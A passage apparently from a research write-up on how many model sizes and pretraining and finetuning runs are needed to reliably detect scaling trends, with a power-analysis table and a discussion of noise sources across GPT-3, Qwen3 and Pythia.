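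Irregular trends are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. Trends on the other 28 were inverse, non-monotonic, noisy, absent or sudden. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends on three. One question-answering task had a non-monotonic trend in the first study and a regular one in the second. Another task looked trendless in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of pretraining loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting such trends reliably as a challenge.

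The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues is more optimistic about small models, but only for pretraining loss when the training data stay the same, and experiments on document-induced behavior change the data. The paper also warns that extrapolation magnifies small errors. For example, if the chatbot line is extended by another factor of ten, to 1.75 trillion parameters, the predicted score is 50%, with a 95% prediction interval from 18% to 81%.

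### How many sizes and runs would be enough?

Suppose the true slope in the teacher task is 0.1 nats per tenfold increase in model size, and single results scatter around the line by 0.093 nats, as the GPT-3 results did. The table shows the chance that a study would detect this slope with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The model sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.4B to 175B parameters, and each pretrained model gets eight finetuning runs, as in the original study.

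| Sizes | Pretraining runs per size | Total pretraining runs | Chance of detecting the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 24% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 71% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 91% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 79% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 91% |

A study with four sizes and one pretraining run at each would miss the slope about three times in four. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, takes about 12 sizes, or four sizes with three runs each. For a fixed number of runs, a few sizes far apart work better than many close together. Lourie and colleagues also recommend this for small-scale experiments. Two sizes are the most efficient, but they can't reveal a bend or a reversal, so four sizes with repeated pretraining are probably the better choice.

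These figures depend heavily on the scatter of 0.093 nats, which is only a rough estimate because it comes from four points. Its 95% interval is about 0.05 to 0.58 nats. Doubling the scatter would roughly quadruple the number of runs needed.

The scatter may also come mostly from finetuning. For davinci-002, the published interval from four runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 nats between finetuning runs. Averaging eight such runs leaves an error of 0.09 nats, enough to explain nearly all the scatter around the line. If pretraining runs did not vary at all, going from 8 to 32 finetuning runs per size would raise the chance of detecting the slope from about a quarter to about two thirds, even with only four sizes. Any variation between pretraining runs would lower that chance, and no amount of finetuning would make up for it. To save compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests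 replacing repeated pretraining with a measurement of how much results vary between the last few saved copies of one run. Those copies share the same starting weights, however, so they probably understate the variation between pretraining runs.

The range of sizes matters as much as the number of runs. The Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B are well matched in other ways, but they cover only about half the logarithmic range of GPT-3, so a study using them would need nearly four times as many runs for the same precision. Pythia has ten sizes between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and one run at each would give about an 80% chance of detecting the slope, assuming all ten models can learn the teacher task. If the two smallest can't, dropping them lowers the chance to about 45%.
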